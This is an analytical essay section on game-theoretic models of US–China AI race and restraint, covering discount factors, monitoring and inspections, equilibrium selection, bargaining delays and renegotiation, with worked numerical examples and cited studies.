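Defenders of the models can reply that the models rarely need exact payoffs. In a single round, the order of the payoffs is often enough, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments rank mutual racing above mutual restraint, negotiators can stop looking for a treaty and ask what might change those preferences. An analyst may be able to establish such a ranking from history, interviews and documents.

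Once the game repeats, the order of the payoffs is no longer enough to predict whether a government will hold back. With T still at 5, P at 1 and S at 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoff order whether R is 4.5 or 1.5. If R is 4.5, the grim-trigger threshold for δ is 0.5/4, or about 0.13, and almost any government would hold back. If R is 1.5, the threshold rises to 3.5/4, or about 0.88, and only a very patient government would.

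The size of the payoffs, as well as their order, also matters in a coordination game. If π is the probability that the other government holds back, then with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs holding back is worth 10π and racing is worth 2π + (1 − π). A government should therefore hold back if π is at least 1/9, or about 11%, and they use this result to argue that inspections need not be perfect. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's stag hunt, which has the same order of payoffs, the government would need to be at least 50% confident that the other will hold back.

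For AI, even how a government ranks the outcomes may depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Governments judge racing and restraint by their uncertain consequences, so they have to weigh the possible gains against the chance of disaster before they can rank them.

The models do not require a value for every payoff. Doubling every payoff, or adding 10 to each, leaves the grim-trigger threshold for δ unchanged, because the threshold equals the ratio (T − R)/(T − P). In principle, an official could reveal this ratio by choosing between certain mutual restraint and a gamble that gives T with probability q and P otherwise. If the official finds the two equally good, then R = qT + (1 − q)P, and the threshold is 1 − q.

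An American official might give up guaranteed mutual restraint only for a gamble with at least a 90% chance of racing alone, with an all-out race as the other outcome. The threshold would then be 0.1. Another official might accept a 50% chance of racing alone, which would make the threshold 0.5. Researchers could ask officials in both countries what odds they would accept, but the officials could not try the gamble before answering, and each would have a reason to give whatever answer might persuade the other country to hold back.

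## Why discount factors cannot be observed

Even if researchers could learn the payoffs by asking officials about gambles, they would still need the discount factor, δ. It depends on a country's patience, the chance that the game continues and, often most of all, the length of a round. A patient country therefore does not necessarily have a high δ.

### Patience, survival and the length of a round

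Pure time preference is how much a government discounts a payoff just because it comes later. If that discount is 5% a year and there is a 60% chance that the game ends within the year, next year's payoff has a weight of 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38.

That weight equals δ only if a round lasts a year, and nothing in the theory ties a round to the calendar. In the grim-trigger condition, a round is the time for which a cheater enjoys T before its rival starts to punish it, so its length depends on how quickly the rival detects cheating and responds. If r is the yearly time preference, h the chance that the game ends within a year, and L the length of a round in years, then

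**δ = [(1 − r)(1 − h)]ᴸ.**

With yearly detection, δ is 0.38. That is below the threshold of 0.5 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so both countries race. With monthly detection, a cheater collects the higher payoff rate for one month instead of twelve. δ rises to 0.38 to the power of 1/12, or about 0.92, and restraint is stable, even though neither government has become more patient and the game is just as likely to end in any given year. The threshold stays at 0.5 because a shorter round shrinks all the payoffs in the same proportion.

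The formula also gives the longest response time at which restraint is still stable. For the same payoffs, this time is ln(0.5)/ln(0.38), or about 0.72 years.

| Time preference per year | Chance the game ends per year | δ with yearly detection | δ with monthly detection | Longest workable response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.93 | 9.1 months |
| 5% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.92 | 8.6 months |
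| 20% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.91 | 7.3 months |
| 5% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.99 | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.5 months |

Even a perfectly patient government would race under yearly detection if it saw a 60% chance each year of the game ending. Replacing a very impatient government with a perfectly patient one allows less than two extra months of response time. Beliefs about when the game will end matter far more. If Washington put the yearly chance at 60% and Beijing put it at 10%, their discount factors would be 0.38 and 0.86. An outsider might conclude that China was more patient, even though the two governments differed only in their AI forecasts.

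The example overstates the benefit of fast detection because it assumes that the gain from cheating builds up steadily. Some gains arrive all at once, as when a country finishes a secret training run and keeps what it learned. Losing mutual restraint lowers the cheater's payoff by 2 a year, and with the weights in the example that loss totals only about 2.1, even if punishment begins immediately. A lump-sum gain larger than that would still tempt a government, so fast detection helps only if the rival can step in before the gain is complete.

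More frequent checks can also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 5% with yearly checks and 46% with monthly checks. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that, when evidence is imperfect, shortening the round can make cooperation harder, although lowering the interest rate never does. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends jointly on discounting and the precision of monitoring. An analyst who learned δ would therefore still need to know how good the evidence was.

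### Why conduct does not reveal it

A government's discount factor, δ, is hard to infer from its behaviour because a high δ and a large temptation to defect can lead to the same behaviour as a low δ and a small temptation.

Suppose a country is holding back, and suppose an analyst could see not only this choice but also how strongly the government preferred it. The margin in favour of restraint is (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R). With R at 3 and P at 1, three very different governments have exactly the same margin:

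| T | δ | Value of keeping restraint | Gain from cheating | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 17 | 1 |

These governments would react differently to a shock, but an observer could not predict this from their earlier conduct. If the yearly chance of AGI rose enough to cut each δ by 10 percent, the first government's δ would fall to 0.54 and it would keep holding back, while the other two would start to race.

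Economists call this an identification problem, and they have studied it in models of people or firms that make the same kind of choice repeatedly as circumstances change. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) credit John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that, for any discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of payoffs explains the observed choices perfectly. More data does not help, because the result already assumes that the researcher knows exactly how often the decision-maker picks each option in each situation. Researchers therefore usually assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, and estimate the rest of the model.

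In 1987 Rust studied when the maintenance superintendent of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, chose to replace engines. He had about ten years of monthly records on one man making one kind of decision, but he still could not estimate the discount factor precisely, so he fixed it in advance. The record of American and Chinese decisions about AI restraint is much shorter, and the decisions vary much more.

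A partial solution is to find something that changes a decision-maker's future payoffs but not the present ones. Economists have looked, for example, at how firms respond now to regulations that will raise their costs later. A firm that cares little about the future should barely react. The equivalent for AI might be a credible announcement that strict inspections will begin in three years. If a government changed its behavior in response, the size of the change would be some evidence about δ.

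Abbring and Daljord proved that this kind of evidence generally narrows the discount factor to a limited set of values, but may leave more than one. For example, suppose a policy brings a gain of 1 next round and a loss of 1 the round after. Its present value is δ − δ², which is 0.16 whether the discount factor δ is 0.2 or 0.8. A very impatient government gives little weight to either effect, and a very patient one sees them nearly cancel out, so both would respond to the policy in the same way.

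The method also depends on what the researcher assumes about unrecorded influences on the choice. Abbring and Daljord note that with almost no assumptions about these influences, every discount factor fits the data again.

A newer approach restricts the payoffs themselves. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that assumptions from economic theory can identify the discount factor, such as that payoffs always rise with some variable or rise at a decreasing rate. The paper extends this result to games between firms by assuming, among other things, that a competitor's past actions do not directly affect a firm's payoff. That may be reasonable for shops deciding whether to open or close, but it fits AI poorly because what China built last year affects what the United States stands to gain this year.

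### Does China plan further ahead?

Without an estimate of δ, commentators often appeal to national character, arguing that China plans decades or centuries ahead while the United States plans around election cycles. Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese state magazine, claims that China can credibly commit to goals 10, 20 or even 30 years away and that few other governments can. Western authors have made similar arguments. *The myth of the master strategist* (Sussex and Clarke, 2022) mentions Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* and Aaron Friedberg's *Getting China Wrong* among the works that credit Beijing with a coherent long-term strategy, and questions that view.

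One popular piece of evidence for China's patience is a misunderstanding. Premier Zhou Enlai supposedly said in the early 1970s that it was too early to judge the French Revolution of 1789. The interpreter later confirmed that Zhou had meant the French unrest of 1968, according to The Diplomat (2020). The same article notes that many of China's famous plans are medium-term and concern domestic policy. Echowall's *When China's long game short-circuits* reviews some of the usual examples of long-term planning and finds solar subsidies that led to debt and waste, and railways and airports built with little coordination. Noahpinion's *No, China doesn't plan 1000 years ahead* cites the US constitution, designed in the late 1700s and still in force, as an American example of long-term planning.

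These examples weaken the stereotype, but they are not good evidence about discount factors. A government can care a great deal about the future and still forecast it badly, and wasteful solar subsidies may have been an expensive way to pursue a long-term aim. The identification problem arises again here, because whether a project seems to show patience depends on what the observer thinks the government wanted.

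Surveys of ordinary people, if anything, suggest the opposite. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used data from 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked whether people would prefer 100 euros now or 154 euros in a year, with the amounts adjusted to local incomes, and then raised or lowered the later payment over four more questions. Someone who valued those two offers equally would have a yearly discount factor of 100/154, or about 0.65. The survey also asked how willing people were to give up something today for a larger benefit later. BBC Science Focus' *Top 10* list of national scores from these questions puts the United States third and does not include China.

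National measures of patience are a weak basis for comparing countries. Falk and colleagues found that patience varies more within countries than between them. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) combined ten national measures from six studies and found that a common factor explained only about 31% of the variation. English-speaking countries generally scored very high on that factor and East Asian countries medium-high, but the paper warns against using its data to rank countries. Countries that scored high on one of the measures, which asked people how much their society should value the future, tended to be less patient about payments.

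The surveys also had trouble separating patience from risk. In a trial run, some people in countries with high or unstable inflation said they would always take the money now because they did not know what it would be worth in a year. Falk and colleagues report in their *Online Appendix* that they therefore told respondents to assume there was no inflation. No one can tell a government to assume that AGI will not arrive, and it would be hard to know whether its officials had done so.

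None of these surveys covered governments, and research on how states treat the future is thin. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, complained that political scientists mostly borrowed the standard discounting model from economics, even though people are known to depart from it. The existing research suggests that horizons change with circumstances. David Edelstein's book *Over the Horizon* studies how great powers weigh present gains against distant threats. A review of the book, Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, describes American horizons towards China as seeming to lengthen after the Taiwan Strait standoff of 1996 and the Hainan Island incident of 2001, a change that a fixed national δ would rule out.

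A short horizon does not always make a state more dangerous. *The Politics of Diversion* links short horizons to more aggressive behaviour abroad, but only when leaders risk losing office by unconstitutional means, such as a coup, rather than in an ordinary election. *A Question of Costliness*, a formal model with an application to the United States and China, finds that shorter horizons can sometimes make a state's signals more credible, because an impatient state is less willing to accept the immediate losses from pretending to be friendly. Under other conditions, shorter horizons encourage hedging and make it harder for a well-meaning state to prove its intentions. Patience has drawbacks too, since it can lead governments to hold out for better terms.

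Suppose the stereotype of a patient China and an impatient United States were true, so that China did not discount the future at all and the United States discounted it by 20% a year. If both saw a 60% chance of the game ending each year, neither could sustain restraint when violations were detected yearly, but both could when they were detected monthly.

### Strategies that work at every high discount factor

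Formal theory handles part of this problem well. If δ is unknown, the players can look for strategies that do not depend on its exact value. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the same strategies must form an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. The paper calls this a Blackwell equilibrium, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who applied the same idea to decisions by a single person in 1962.

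Grim trigger passes this test if each side can see exactly what the other has done (perfect monitoring). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is an equilibrium at every discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9, so neither government needs to know which value is correct. The two governments' discount factors can differ, as long as both are high enough, and so can those of factions within a government, as Cavounidis and colleagues note.

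A version of the folk theorem provably survives under perfect monitoring. In some games, the harshest punishments require players to randomise and may no longer be available. The prisoner's dilemma does not have this problem because its harshest punishment is to race, which requires no randomising.

This makes the models more useful, because analysts can work with a minimum discount factor instead of measuring the actual one, which is impossible. It does not show that the governments meet the minimum, and in the example with yearly detection they do not. Although governments cannot make each other more patient, they can improve their chances of meeting it by installing sensors, admitting inspectors and preparing a response in advance.

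### Evidence that each side gathers alone

The answer fails when monitoring is private, so that each government has only its own evidence about the other. Cavounidis and colleagues consider the case where this evidence is also conditionally independent, meaning that, given what both countries did, a mistake by Chinese intelligence makes a mistake by American intelligence no more or less likely. They also assume that any report is possible whatever the countries did, so a false alarm can never be ruled out. Under these assumptions, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is racing in every round, no matter how patient both sides are.

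Suppose both governments plan to hold back, and each plans to race if its own intelligence suggests that the other is cheating. Chinese analysts then report suspicious activity at an American data centre. In equilibrium, China expects the United States to follow the plan, so it must conclude that the report is a false alarm. China also learns nothing from the report about what American analysts have seen, so it can't use the report to predict what the United States will do next. China's best choice is therefore the same as after a clean report, and it has no reason to carry out its threat. The same reasoning applies to the American threat, so both governments can cheat without fear of punishment, and restraint collapses.

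Threats can still work if China is exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing, because it may then base its choice on the report it receives. Game theorists have built cooperative equilibria on this idea. In 2004, Hitoshi Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent evidence, but he assumed that the players know the discount factor.

The later reward that would make a government exactly indifferent between racing and holding back depends on its discount factor, δ. Holding back gives up 2 today (T − R), so the reward must be worth 2 today. If δ is 0.8, an extra 2.5 next round makes the government indifferent. The same reward is worth 2.025 today if δ is 0.81, so the government strictly prefers to hold back, and 1.975 if δ is 0.79, so it strictly prefers to race.

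Spreading the reward over many rounds does not help. Cavounidis and colleagues show that if a stream of rewards balanced the temptation to race at every δ in some range, however narrow, it would also have to balance it at a δ of zero. That is impossible, because a player with a δ of zero cares only about today, when racing has the higher payoff.

The result is less bleak than it sounds, partly because the theorem requires strategies to be exactly optimal. The mismatch in the example is only 0.025, and a real government might not change its policy over so little. A government may also know its own δ reasonably well even if its rival does not, a case the paper does not address. The paper calls conditional independence a special assumption and leaves open what happens under other kinds of private monitoring.

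The result also depends on the game. In an example that resembles Chicken, where mutual restraint gives each player a payoff of 4, the paper constructs a Blackwell equilibrium in which both players hold back every other round, provided δ is at least 18/23 (about 0.78). In a coordination game, restraint can last without monitoring because it is stable even in a single round.

For two countries in a prisoner's dilemma, however, the theorem is a reason for caution about relying on spies and satellites. American agencies watch Chinese laboratories and Chinese agencies watch American ones. Their sources and blind spots differ, so their errors may well be close to independent. Better intelligence would not solve the problem as long as false alarms remained possible, because neither side would know what the other had seen.

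Shared evidence solves part of the problem. If inspectors give both governments the same report at the same time, monitoring is public, and each side knows what the other is reacting to. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 did roughly this for military forces by letting any member obtain the photographs that another member took on its surveillance flights.

Cavounidis and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for imperfect public evidence, but one of its conditions is that the evidence can distinguish one player's cheating from another's. Their prisoner's dilemma example fails this condition. Both players see a good signal 90% of the time if both cooperate, 80% if either one cheats and 10% if both do. After a bad signal they can only punish each other, so even very patient players lose part of the gain from cooperation. A jump in the world price of AI chips would be evidence of this kind, since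 it might mean that somebody was building a large data centre but wouldn't show who, whereas an inspection report on a particular site would show whose it was.

Joint inspections are likely to be slower than national intelligence, because the two governments have to agree on access and then on what the inspectors found. In the example with a 60% yearly chance of the game ending, the governments would have about eight and a half months to respond after the first breach. If a lone racer stood to gain 9 instead of 5, they would have about three and a half months.

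## Why the theory does not say which equilibrium will be played

Suppose both governments knew every payoff, and each had a discount factor of 0.9, far above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium, but so would permanent racing and many arrangements that favour one country over the other.

### Many equilibria from the same payoffs

The table uses the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If either country departs from a pattern, both race forever afterward. The last column gives the lowest δ at which neither country gains by departing.

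| Pattern | Average US payoff | Average Chinese payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always race | 1 | 1 | Any |
| They take turns racing alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always hold back | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| China always holds back, the US races every third round | 3.67 | 2 | 0.74 |
| China always holds back, the US races every second round | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

With δ at 0.9, all five patterns are equilibria, and so are the versions of the last two that favour China instead. China accepts the bottom row because an average of 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get from permanent racing.

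The folk theorem generalises this example. It states that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 here because a country that always races never gets less. In 1988, Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

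Watching the two countries does not settle which equilibrium they are in. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that over any finite stretch of play, subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out almost no behaviour. For example, two governments could race for five years and then hold back, with both racing permanently if either later broke that restraint. Neither would gain by holding back early, so this is an equilibrium. An observer in the fourth year could not tell this pattern from a permanent race.

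When a repeated game has many equilibria, economists have often assumed that players will settle on the best one. That assumption does not account for what happens to a player who tries for the best equilibrium when the other player does not.

### The cost of holding back alone

A government that is unsure of its rival can be modeled as choosing between two strategies, grim trigger and always racing. The table shows the government's payoff from each strategy over the whole game.

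| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Always race** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

When δ is 0.8, the payoffs are 15 and 4 in the top row, and 9 and 5 in the bottom row. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between two such equilibria in 1988. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better bet for a player who thinks the rival equally likely to play either one. Grim trigger passes this test if its row has the larger total:

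R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The term δP/(1 − δ) cancels, leaving (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

**δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).**

For the standard payoffs, this threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If S falls from 0 to −5, it rises to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The grim-trigger threshold stays at 0.5 because it does not depend on S. A country that is certain its rival will hold back never expects to receive S, but a country with doubts has to consider it. Two governments with δ at 0.7 could sustain restraint at either value of S, but restraint would be the better bet only if S was 0.

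The same comparison gives the minimum confidence a government needs. If π is the chance that the rival plays grim trigger, holding back is the better choice when

π ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T].

When the discount factor δ is 0.8, a government needs to be about 14% confident that its rival will hold back too if S, the payoff from holding back alone, is 0. It needs to be 50% confident if S is −5. For AI, S could be very low if holding back alone for a single round let the rival take a lasting lead. Fear of that outcome could keep two patient governments racing even though both would honour an agreement if they trusted it.

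### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 experimental papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game continued, so the chance of continuing served as δ. Participants played many games, usually with a new partner each time.

Experience made a large difference. In their seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. When the games were sorted by risk dominance instead, 16% cooperated where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56% where it was. By the fifteenth game, these rates were 20% and 63%.

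Four of the games isolate the effect of S. After rescaling, all four have T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.75, so the grim-trigger threshold is 0.5 in each.

| S | Participants | Confidence needed to cooperate | Cooperated in round 1 of the seventh game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | 11% | 59% |
| 0 | 114 | 20% | 54% |
| −1 | 42 | 33% | 40% |
| −15 | 20 | 80% | 0% |

Different laboratories ran these games, and only 20 people played the last one, so the exact rates deserve little weight. But the pattern does not fit well with the idea that people cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives a stricter threshold from a set of axioms. In the paper's experiments, this threshold predicted behaviour better than the usual one where their predictions differed.

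Risk dominance does not reliably predict cooperation either. In the standard example, shown in the second row of the table, barely half the participants cooperated, although they needed only 20% confidence in their partners for cooperation to be the better choice. In another game, with δ at 0.875, cooperation was risk-dominant but only 30% tried it. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation rates are high only when cooperation is the better choice even for players who seriously doubt their partners.

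Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had started by cooperating, so groups near the borderline could end up cooperating or defecting depending on whom their members happened to meet first. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who take the risky but efficient option in a stag hunt are more likely to cooperate in repeated games. If leaders differ in the same way, a change of leader could change the equilibrium even if the payoffs stayed the same.

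### Talk and shared expectations

If players fail to cooperate because they doubt each other, removing the doubt should restore cooperation. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) tested this in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*. They varied the payoffs and the number of players, since cooperation is riskier when it depends on more people. In the version where doubt should have been greatest, fewer than 1% of choices after the opening rounds were cooperative. When participants could exchange free-form messages before playing, initial cooperation rose to 95% and ongoing cooperation to 80%.

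The researchers also tested messages in a game with a lower δ, where cooperation was only just an equilibrium, and the messages did not lead to successful cooperation. Messages helped people choose between equilibria, but they could not replace the incentive to keep to the chosen one.

*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains the effect in terms of S, the payoff to a player who holds back alone. If talking has made a player certain that the other will cooperate, that player can ignore the loss from holding back alone. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a separate critical discount factor for games with communication and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

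These results give the two governments a reason to talk even when nothing they say is binding. But the participants knew the payoffs, could see every move and stood to lose only a little money. A government that plans to race also gives up nothing by promising restraint.

Talk works best when there is something obvious to agree on. Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to expect it. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is a focal point because "none" is a natural limit, whereas no particular cap on training computation stands out to both countries. The "minimum guardrails" of the Shenzhen summit are even less promising as a focal point because they are undefined.

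### Bargaining over which agreement to enforce

Governments that both want restraint may still disagree about its terms. The United States might favour a cap that preserves its lead, while China might favour one that lets it catch up or that comes with access to advanced chips. Both might prefer either deal to a race.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that nearly all international cooperation has this structure. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in enforcing it. Earlier theorists had asked whether a given issue was a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, and Fearon replies that it is usually both.

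In his model there are two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. They bargain through a war of attrition, in which each state holds out until one accepts the other's deal. While they wait, both are worse off than if they cooperated. Once they agree, they enforce the deal with a grim trigger.

Suppose the winner of the bargaining gets 1 a year, the loser gets 0, and each loses 5 a year until they agree. If both discount the future at a yearly rate r, winning instead of losing is worth 1/r in total. Holding out for another year costs 5. In an equilibrium with delay, each state must be indifferent between giving in and waiting a little longer, so the chance per year that its rival gives in, h, must satisfy

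h × (1/r) = 5, or h = 5r.

Either state may give in first, so agreement arrives at a rate of 10r a year and the expected delay is 1/(10r) years. More generally, if the first state gets x under its preferred deal and y under the other, the second gets 1 − x and 1 − y, and the yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, the expected delay is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

The delay grows as r falls. Patient states value the better deal more because they expect to enjoy it for longer, and they mind waiting less.

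| Discount rate per year | Weight on next year's payoff | Expected delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 5 years | 18% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1 year | 63% |
| 50% | 0.61 | 2.4 months | 99% |
| 97% | 0.38 | 1.2 months | Over 99% |

The 10% row is Fearon's own example. The last row is the earlier case of a government that sees a 60% chance each year that the game will end. Governments that expect AGI soon might therefore agree quickly, if they can enforce the agreement. If they cannot, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon expects them to produce vague declarations or nothing. The public statements on AI so far fit this description, but they also fit the early stages of a real negotiation.

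Faster inspections make a deal easier to enforce, as in the earlier examples, and in Fearon's model this improvement in monitoring does not lengthen the bargaining as greater patience does. Faster inspections could still prolong the bargaining if they made a second deal enforceable where only one had been before, because the states could then disagree over which deal to choose.

The prediction of delay is weaker than it looks from the formula. The war of attrition has other equilibria in which one state may give in at once. Fearon also allows only two deals, while real negotiators can settle on something in between. If states can make any offer and each knows how much delay hurts the other, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If that information is private, some equilibria still involve long delays, because a state holds out to show that delay hurts it little.

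Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms, although Dulles knew the arms race was expensive. By the time of the first strategic arms treaties in 1972, satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem, and the hardest disputes were over which missiles to count and at what levels.

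The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, thought American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get. From outside, a government that will never agree looks much like one that is waiting for a better offer. The same ambiguity would arise if Washington rejected a Chinese proposal because it expected its lead in chips to win it a better one later.

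### Whether governments would carry out the punishment

Grim trigger depends on a threat that would hurt both countries if carried out. After the United States cheats, China can race forever and get 1 a round, or it can propose that both resume restraint and get 3 a round again. If each country expects such a proposal to succeed, the threat deters neither.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this objection into a test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it allows is worse for both players than another future it allows. Grim trigger fails this test because it allows both permanent restraint and permanent racing, and both countries prefer restraint.

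Farrell conjectured that only permanent racing would pass the test in a prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), using punishments that benefit the punisher. The cheater holds back for a while as its rival races, and then both return to restraint. The rival gets 5 a round during the punishment, so it has no reason to end it early.

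With the standard payoffs and one round of punishment, cheating brings no gain if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. The cheater also has to accept the punishment. If it refuses and races, it gets 1 instead of 0, but the punishment starts again and lowers its payoff in the next round by 3, so it accepts if δ is at least 1/3. Farrell and Maskin (1989) report in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that well-chosen punishments of this kind can sustain cooperation at the same discount factors as before.

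Their general theorem covers many other games. In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017), Günther found a mistake in one step of the proof, but the theorem's conditions still hold. In *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (1989), Evans and Maskin added that in almost any two-player game, sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium that passes the test.

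The reply answers the logical objection better than the practical one. A country that had secretly exceeded a training cap would have to stop work while its rival caught up or moved ahead. If S were −5, refusing would leave it 6 better off immediately and 8 worse off in the next round, so it would accept one round of punishment only if δ were at least 0.75. The truce that ended the dispute over the affiliates rule was closer to forgetting the matter than to punishing an offender.

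### How far risk narrows the possibilities

A sufficiently dangerous race can rule out some equilibria without any agreement between the players. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows this in a model of two firms. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above this threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

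A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. If the firms are level at the safety threshold, they can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing together at speed g. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold.

If both firms race rather than pace, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below that value, joint racing is worth more to them than joint pacing, and pacing cannot last. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, so racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. When λ is between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms would prefer to pace.

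With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. One of the paper's examples falls between them and shows why a firm cannot reach the better equilibrium alone. In this example, a firm with a small lead can either race at once or slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once.

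These results concern strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider every subgame-perfect equilibrium, including those in which firms remember and punish past conduct. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, the theory does predict a single outcome, which is that firms that start level at the safety threshold race forever.

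The paper also derives a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium under certain conditions on g and the discount rate. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying partly on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, so no equilibrium can be so risky that it gives a firm less than this minimum. But the ceiling can't rule out racing between the two cutoffs. Racing is an equilibrium there, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the risk from racing.

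Memory can even add an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, firms that are patient enough can sustain an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development, and both do better than they would by pacing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm uses new models internally before releasing them, so its rival sees its progress only after a lag, L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. The table applies the paper's formula to the same numbers, with a discount rate of 3. The units of time are arbitrary.

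| Hazard, λ | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Racing and pacing | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | Any |

Any lag also makes joint racing an equilibrium again at the top of the hazard range. Joint racing is then a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard is, although Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard that does not require every threat to be believable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators who track their internal models. Between countries, inspectors would have to do that job.

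Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that their results might extend to the two countries, and governments would differ from profit-maximising firms in ways that have opposing effects. A government should care about the people a disaster would kill as well as its own lost income, which favours pacing. It might also mind its rival's progress more than a firm would. In the example, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. Pacing therefore becomes possible at lower levels of risk, but the range in which the outcome depends on expectations grows by half.

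Governments would probably also dispute the pacing equilibrium's requirement that the leader let its rival catch up. When one firm is ahead and chooses to pace or pause, the other races until it draws level, and they advance together only after that. If the United States were ahead, it would have to let China catch up. That might be worth it to avoid a disaster, but Fearon's patient states would hold out for years rather than make that sort of concession.

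## Why AI development does not repeat the same game

A game is stationary if its choices, payoffs and probabilities are the same in every round. The grim-trigger condition assumes a stationary game, but AI development is unlikely to be one. The payoffs may grow from year to year as AI spreads through the economy, or jump in a single round, for example when a country is about to automate its AI research. The game may also end when AGI arrives.

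### Steady growth and a rising temptation

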